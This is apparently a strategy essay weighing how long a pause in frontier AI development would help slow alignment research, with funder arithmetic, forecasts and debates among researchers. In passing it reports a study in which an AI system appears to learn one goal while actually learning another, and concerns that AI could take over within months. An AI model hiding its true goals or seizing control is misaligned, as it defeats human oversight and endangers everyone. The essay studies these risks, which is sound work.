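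MIRI also saw more hope in politics than before, because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the aim as international agreements that halt frontier development for a very long time. MIRI continued some research, and one staff member, Lisa Thiergart, objected that research was still its greater strength in the medium to long term. The decision makes sense if effort and delay are complements, since theory that cannot be finished in time is worth little. But it also means that some of the people best prepared to do research during a long delay now spend their time trying to bring one about.

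A public funder has changed course too. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme that develops mathematical guarantees for AI systems. In spring 2025, ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare bids for a single £18 million award. The winner would develop AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools, and ARIA invited applicants to found new non-profits to do this. Second-phase bids were due on 1 October.

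Less than two months after that date, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the pace of frontier AI had "fundamentally altered our path". According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled that whole part of the programme. It now concentrates on the tools themselves. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes these as a way for fleets of AI agents to produce work with mathematical proofs that the work meets its specification.

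ARIA made this change because it decided that general AI models would make its specialised ones unnecessary, not because it had given up on theory. It still funds research on which systems mathematicians can model and prove things about. Faster AI may even have shortened the time the programme needed to mature. But for anyone who had started to build an organisation around the £18 million award, the research plan lost most of its value when ARIA's expectations about AI changed within a year.

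### What would a long agreement be for?

The international agreements discussed earlier are long enough for slow research, but alignment is only one of their purposes. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that Plan A's ten-year delay addresses a ranked list of problems: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. Alignment research bears mainly on the first, and governments would have to use the same ten years to address the others.

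MIRI, whose researchers drafted Plan S, would end a halt only once people's knowledge of AI, and their justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed" and developers could keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. These conditions leave room for decades of theoretical work. MIRI acknowledges that regulators may find it hard to tell when the conditions have been met.

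That difficulty is one reason Soares proposes enhancing human intelligence, or running human minds on computers, instead of building superintelligent AI from scratch. He thinks officials could recognise success more easily and the risks would be far lower. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, go further, believing that people should not even try to align superintelligence at their present level of ability. On that view, researchers should use even a long delay mostly for biology and neuroscience, and leave alignment theory to the smarter people who would follow.

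Limiting chips or setting a condition for ending a halt would not in itself fund any theorists. Companies have the models and compute for experiments, so they would naturally employ most of the people doing fast alignment research. Reserving compute for safety does little for a mathematician who mainly needs a salary. Governments, universities and philanthropists would probably have to pay for long-run theory, and commit the money for about as long as the agreement was meant to last.

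Slow agendas would need little money compared with the cost of AI. If 200 theorists cost $300,000 a year each, ten years of their work would cost $600 million, less than a tenth of the roughly $8 billion that makes up 1% of Anthropic's compute commitments. Experienced researchers are much scarcer than money. The commenter on MIRI's update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find original approaches to the core problem, many of them with similar assumptions. A large programme would have to recruit from outside that group and spend its first years training people.

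### Which delays are long enough?

The table compares published guesses about slow agendas with four lengths of delay. It assumes that dangerous AI is two years away without a delay and that work on the agendas starts now. Raymond Arnold's figures are lengths of pause, so they compare directly with the delays.

| Agenda | Stated need | Six weeks | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
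| Deep conceptual work without much help from AI | A pause of 10 to 30 years (Arnold) | No | No | No | In the lower half of the range |
| The same work with help from closely restricted AI | A pause of 3 to 10 years (Arnold) | No | No | Near the low end of the range | Yes |
| Solving alignment, or clearing up much of the confusion about it | Possibly within 10 years, perhaps much sooner (the commenter on MIRI's update) | If it takes about 2 years | If it takes up to 3 years | If it takes up to 7 years | Yes |
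| Biological enhancement of human intelligence | More than 10 years, and then time for research (Carlsmith) | No | No | No | Possibly |

These are personal guesses, mostly from people who think the work is important. The timing of a full explanation of neural networks is even harder to estimate, because Google DeepMind's team still considers it far out of reach, while Cammarata is much more hopeful.

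A five-year delay is too short for conceptual work at its traditional pace but could be enough if AI helps, so its value to slow agendas depends heavily on whether AI is good at conceptual research. The delays that companies have adopted, which add up to about 40 days at most, make almost no difference to any row of the table.

### How many years are enough?

Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two. In November he went further and claimed that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for this and treats alignment as a matter of running a company carefully. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown.

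In an online exchange with Arnold, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a well-run one-year pause would lower the risk to about 20%, from about 40% with only a token effort. He had very little confidence in these figures, which assume a moderately competent company that takes the danger somewhat seriously. By a one-year pause he meant devoting a year's worth of a company's resources, so putting half its researchers and compute into well-chosen safety work for two years would also count, if this happened around the time AI fully automates AI research.

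Greenblatt and Lifland may disagree less than it appears from their numbers. If every further year also halved the risk, it would fall from 40% to 5% in three years and below 1% in a little over five. It would take longer if the easiest improvements came first. A year could therefore be extremely valuable and still leave a risk that Lifland would not accept.

They do disagree about what to aim for. Greenblatt thought it better to focus on getting from 40% to 20% than on reaching an acceptable level, because a one-year pause is much easier to get than a 20-year one. He put the chance that alignment requires a pause of 10 to 30 years at about 5%, and said that even a 50% chance would not change his strategy.

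His plan also depends less on slow agendas. People would have to make one AI trustworthy enough to take over aligning its successors, and he doubted that this requires decades of philosophy. Arnold replied that people need careful conceptual thinking to know whether even that first AI is trustworthy, because fixing a fault they can detect may only replace it with one they can't. Greenblatt agreed that such thinking may be necessary, but disagreed that it would likely take 10 to 30 years.

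If Greenblatt is right, a year is best spent mostly on fast work, with some conceptual work on how to judge an AI before handing over to it. A year spent this way could, if Arnold is right, give people false confidence just when the decision matters most.

### Why the later years may be worth more

Some benefits only appear after a long delay. Wei Dai, who favours a pause combined with human enhancement, argued in another online exchange that success may require people to solve several problems, all of them correctly. He illustrated this with a simple formula. Let the chance of solving one problem after a delay of x years be

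f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10).

The chance f(x) of solving one problem with a delay of x years is 50% without a delay, and each ten years of delay halves the chance of failure. If there are four such problems and their chances are independent, the chance of solving all of them is f(x) to the fourth power.

| Delay | One problem | Four problems, all necessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| Six weeks | 50% | 6% |
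| 1 year | 53% | 8% |
| 5 years | 65% | 17% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |

With one problem, the first year of delay is the most valuable, and each later year adds less. With four, the gain per year rises from about 1.7 percentage points at the start to 2.9 after ten years before it starts to fall. It rises because solving three of the four problems achieves nothing in this example, so early progress on some of them has little value until the others are close to solved. Real problems are rarely so strict, and a partial solution to alignment may lower the risk even if governments handle the concentration of power badly.

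Human enhancement can make the later years of a delay more valuable for a different reason. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away without a delay, and the first enhanced researchers could start work in 15 years. A ten-year delay would push dangerous AI back to 12 years from now, before they had started, while a 20-year delay would give them seven years to work. Each later group of enhanced researchers might speed up the work further.

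Wei Dai also argues that if people learned enough during a delay to recognise that development should wait until the risk is acceptable, they could extend the delay for as long as they needed. The last months before they reached that understanding would be worth far more than earlier months. A short delay could be enough if people happened to reach it in that time, but nobody can plan on that.

Longer delays are also more likely to fail before they end. One member of the Plan A team guessed that an agreement has an even chance of lasting ten years. At the same yearly risk, a 20-year delay has a 25% chance of lasting to the end. If dangerous AI arrives as soon as the agreement fails, the expected chance of success under a planned 20-year delay falls from 59% to 34% in the example with four problems. This is still far better than the 8% from a guaranteed one-year delay, but it removes almost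 half of the gain from planning a longer one.

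## How should a funder or researcher weigh a possible delay?

A funder who must decide today whether to back a theory of agency does not know whether anyone will delay dangerous AI, or for how long. Take the slow agenda from the earlier example, which needs 5 to 15 years and faces a deadline in four. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no delay, a 30% chance of a two-year delay and a 20% chance of a six-year delay. The agenda's chance of finishing in time is 0%, 10% or 50% in these cases, so its overall chance is

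0.5 × 0% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 13%.

The overall chance of success is 13%, averaged across the cases with and without a delay. Using the average delay of 1.8 years gives 8%, which is too low. The first year of delay achieves nothing and each later year adds 10 percentage points, so 1.8 years adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. The same formula gives a chance of minus 10% without a delay, when the actual chance is zero. Since that case has a probability of one half, the error lowers the overall figure by 5 points.

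For faster work, using the average delay instead overstates the chance of finishing in time. If an agenda needs 1 to 5 years, it has a 75% chance without a delay and a 100% chance with either delay, or 87.5% overall. Using the average delay would give 100%.

More than three quarters of the slow agenda's 13% chance of success comes from the possibility of a six-year delay. If the deadline were only two years away, its chance would be 6%, all from that possibility. A funder who used the average delay would then wrongly conclude that the agenda had no chance.

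The average time until dangerous AI arrives is still the right number for the budget. At the earlier figure of $300,000 per theorist, a group of 20 costs $6 million a year. Funding the group until dangerous AI arrives would take 5.8 years on average and cost about $35 million. Each percentage point of the chance of success then costs about $2.7 million, or less if the group finishes early.

### When money and danger depend on the delay

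The 13% figure applies only if the agenda has staff and money from the start. If the chance of that is only 40%, the chance of success falls to 5.2%, and a grant that made the funding certain would add 7.8 percentage points.

Governments that agreed to a six-year delay would probably also spend more on research. Suppose the chance that someone else funds the agenda is 20% without a delay, 40% with a two-year delay and 80% with a six-year delay, which averages 38%. The agenda then has a 9.2% chance of succeeding without the funder's grant. Multiplying 38% by the 13% chance that the agenda succeeds if funded gives only 4.9%, because it ignores that others are most likely to fund the agenda when the delay is long, which is also when it is most likely to succeed. The funder's own grant therefore adds only 3.8 percentage points, raising the chance of success from 9.2% to 13%.

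But money that follows a delay may come too late. Suppose that, in the six-year case, the research has a 40% chance of being funded now and a 40% chance of being funded only when the delay begins, four years from now. The overall chance is then 6%, and a grant today adds 7 percentage points. So a funder who expects others to eventually pay for slow research still has a good reason to pay for the first few years.

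A pause could also reduce funding. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". If the chance of funding fell to 20% in the six-year case and stayed at 40% in the two-year case, the slow agenda's overall chance would be 3.2%. But an AI winter would also delay dangerous AI for longer, so a theorist with secure funding from outside the industry might benefit.

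The danger may also depend on the delay. Governments careful enough to stop for six years would probably also insist on good monitoring, which would leave less danger for a theory to remove. Or governments might act only after a frightening incident, in which case delays would happen mostly where AI is most dangerous. The table compares these possibilities. In every row, the average risk of catastrophe is 42%, the agenda is funded from the start, and a finished theory prevents the catastrophe.

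| Where delays happen | Risk with no delay | Risk with 2 years | Risk with 6 years | Risk removed by the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in safe and dangerous worlds | 42% | 42% | 42% | 5.5 points |
| Mainly in safer worlds | 60% | 30% | 15% | 2.4 points |
| Mainly in more dangerous worlds | 30% | 50% | 60% | 7.5 points |

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives some support for the last row. It recommends lobbying Congress or the Trump administration for a pause if an incident occurs that is roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. But an incident makes danger more visible, not necessarily greater. A funder who is unsure which row applies should not count on more than the 2.4 points.

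### What forecasters expect

Prediction markets are little help in estimating these probabilities. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, has a market on whether xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI will "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons before Jan 1, 2027". An undated price on Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* implied a 13% chance. The market pays out for a halt of any length to work on any single model. Anthropic's six-week postponement seems to qualify, although it probably moves the deadline by only two or three days.

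On 10 October 2026, Polymarket, a rival exchange, posted "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic announced its postponement on 30 November, a month after that deadline.

The odds a year earlier were far lower. Late in 2025, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) put the chance of a statement "committing to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026" at 0.5%. A related question gave a 0.1% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce "pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons" by the same date. These low odds partly reflect how little time was left before both questions expired.

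None of these questions covers a binding slowdown or the length of a delay. Estimates of the chance that laws or treaties will postpone dangerous AI by at least two years, and by at least six, would be more useful. For now, a funder has to guess, and the guess matters a great deal. For example, if the chance of a two-year delay is 10% and the chance of a six-year delay is 2%, the slow agenda's chance of success is 2% instead of 13%.

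In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long should superintelligence arrive in 2027, and also bad if it would fail should superintelligence arrive later. A slow agenda alone fails the first test, and a programme of only quick repairs to current models may fail the second. A funder can pass both tests by supporting some of each kind of work.

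### The 2022 case for buying time

Researchers can also try to bring about the delay themselves. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were doing so. Larsen's group wanted that share to be 40 to 60%, because a delay gives everyone in the field more time.

Much of the work they had in mind was persuasion backed by research, including meetings with AI company staff, tests for dangerous behaviour, and papers that studied theoretical worries through experiments. One such paper showed that an AI system can appear to learn one goal while learning another.

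Their argument depends on several premises. They expected artificial general intelligence in 5 to 15 years, trusted that worried company leaders would slow down, and thought existing approaches to alignment would probably fail. They also believed that researchers differ much more in their ability to do alignment research than in their ability to buy time, so having a typical researcher switch to buying time would lose little alignment progress.

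They roughly estimated that each hour spent buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They considered some of the estimate's assumptions conservative, but were already revising it when they published the post.

### What would repay a year of one person's work?

If 300 people work on alignment, delaying AI development by one working day gives the field 300 more researcher-days. Someone who gives up a year of research, or 250 working days, makes up for it by delaying development by 0.83 of a working day (250/300), or about 1.2 calendar days.

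Most people can't gain a day of delay directly, but they may be able to make a policy that would cause one more likely. The table shows how much one person's year of work would have to raise the chance of each policy. The estimates of delay come from Lifland, from Gould and Bostock, and from Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap research compute.

| Policy | Estimated delay | Increase in its chance that repays one year |
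|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 41 to 61 percentage points |
| 14-day wait before a new model does AI research | 37 days | 3.3 points |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 1 point |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About 1 year | 0.3 points |

A well-placed adviser or a researcher with an alarming result may be able to raise the chance of a 60-day wait by one percentage point, but that is a lot to expect of an average newcomer. A hundred people working for a year would together have to raise it by 97 points, which is hardly possible unless they also make other policies more likely.

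The figure of 300 researchers dates from 2022 and is probably far too low now. Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 people to safety-related work in late 2026. The break-even falls to 0.42 of a working day with 600 researchers, and to 0.25 with 1,000.

AI agents now do much of the research too. This alone doesn't change the break-even point, because a researcher who switches to working on a delay also gives up the agents' help. But the break-even point falls if the delay comes later, when agents can do more. If a day of research is then worth five times as much as a day now, 300 researchers would each need an extra 0.17 of a day to make up for the year of research lost when one researcher switches.

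The calculation also counts every researcher-day equally. This is reasonable for fast work, but extra days don't help the slow agenda unless the total delay exceeds a year.

### Thirty thousand people on the other side

Some readers objected in 2022 that about 30,000 people were advancing AI capabilities, a hundred for every alignment researcher. If progress were proportional to the work these people did, delaying it by 0.83 of a working day would mean removing 25,000 person-days of work. Someone who spent a year working on delay would therefore have to persuade 100 people to spend a year on something else. The estimates of 30,000 capabilities workers and 300 alignment researchers are both out of date, but the objection depends only on their ratio.

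The size of the capabilities workforce doesn't by itself make research a better choice than working on delay, because a larger workforce also leaves alignment researchers with less time. The objection to working on delay is that people in capabilities have reasons to resist it. Any company would welcome a cheap alignment method, whereas a slowdown threatens its plans and its employees' careers. This objection is strong against persuading people one at a time but weaker against rules, since a cap on compute would slow all 30,000 capabilities workers at once.

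Not all capabilities researchers oppose a slowdown, either. *Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies. But in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown in which progress would still be much faster than it is today. Such a slowdown could make an intelligence explosion less dangerous, but it would give a ten-year research programme almost no extra time.

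Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, goes much further. He thinks it is no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company, because the situation is so dangerous and because each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. By the arithmetic above, one capabilities researcher who stops for a year directly gives the alignment field only 2.5 extra researcher-days. If that person does alignment research instead, the field gains another 250. Irving's argument for stopping therefore depends mostly on others following, and Mowshowitz was not yet convinced that the danger justified stopping unilaterally.

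### When advocacy fails

Advocacy can also reduce the time available for alignment research. In a reply to Larsen and colleagues, habryka argued that warnings about powerful AI had mostly made people keener to help build it, to have a say in its use. Safety-minded people had joined AI companies to gain influence, and habryka thought the main result was faster development. Habryka also feared that campaigning would tempt people to exaggerate, and that a community organised around politics would soon lose its ability to think clearly.

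Even a modest chance of losing time can reverse the calculation. Suppose a year of advocacy has a 20% chance of gaining ten working days and a 10% chance of losing ten. The expected gain is one day, slightly more than the 0.83 needed to justify leaving research. If the chance of losing ten days is 12%, the expected gain falls to 0.8 of a day, and the person should have stayed in research.

Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people overrate the dangers of public involvement and regulation. She thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, that too little regulation would do far more harm than too much, and that badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident. She and habryka, a commenter, differ most on this last point. As a warning, habryka cited nuclear power, where environmentalists' opposition and heavy regulation held back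 the industry without, in habryka's view, making plants safer. If AI rules had the same effect, Grace would count much of it as a success.

Events since 2022 don't settle the disagreement. AI companies have grown enormously, as habryka would have expected, but commercial success explains their growth at least as well as warnings do. Some company leaders now favour slowing down, as Larsen and colleagues hoped, but Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face incident.

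Persuading companies to slow down can also do harm if only the careful ones listen. Thomas Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. He and his co-authors guessed in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less cautious developers. They preferred measures that slow the whole field.

### Who should keep doing research?

The break-even of 0.83 applies to the first person who switches. If half of the 300 researchers switched permanently, only 150 would be left to use the time gained, and each year of advocacy would have to produce a full year of delay to break even.

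Let T be the number of years until the deadline, s the share of researchers who work on delay, and D the delay in years if all of them did. If delay is proportional to s, the total amount of research, measured in years of work by the whole field, is

(1 − s)(T + Ds).

If researchers are equally able, the best share to switch to working on a delay is s = 1/2 − T/(2D), where T is the number of years until the deadline and D is the number of years the whole field could gain by working on nothing else. This share is always below half, and nobody should switch if D is no greater than T. If the deadline is four years away, a share of 40% is best only if D is 20 years. On these assumptions, the recommendation of 40 to 60% looks much too high.

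Differences in ability could justify keeping some people in alignment research instead of moving them to work on buying time. Suppose three of the 300 researchers each contribute as much as 100 typical ones. A typical researcher who left for a year would make up for the lost research by gaining 0.42 of a working day of delay, while one of those three would have to gain 42. Nearly everyone else could switch with little loss to research. But Larsen and colleagues, who wanted people with promising agendas to stay in research, admitted that it is extremely hard to tell which of the most promising tenth of junior researchers will become exceptional, and that some of the most difficult work on buying time may need rare talent too. habryka, who was personally considering such work, favoured more people doing it but was alarmed by the idea of 10,000.

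The case for switching has since become more urgent. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause because he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic thinks that without a slowdown, superintelligence will arrive in perhaps early 2028, and that most nontechnical people in AI safety should now try to get a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. They could try to influence the companies directly or California's government, which Jurkovic considers more promising than Washington unless there is a much worse incident.

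Technical researchers can contribute to a slowdown without becoming campaigners. Jurkovic suggests that they measure how far AI has automated AI research, track how companies divide their compute, and investigate incidents from inside the companies. A regulator would need the data on automation and compute to enforce a slowdown, and the investigations could persuade people that a slowdown is necessary.

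Jurkovic would keep some people on alignment and control in case no pause comes, especially to make the first automated AI researchers safe. That work is fast, but slow agendas also need a few people in case the campaign succeeds and the delay is long. A six-year delay would not help a theory that nobody is developing, so if only two or three people understand a theory well, they should probably be the last to leave it.
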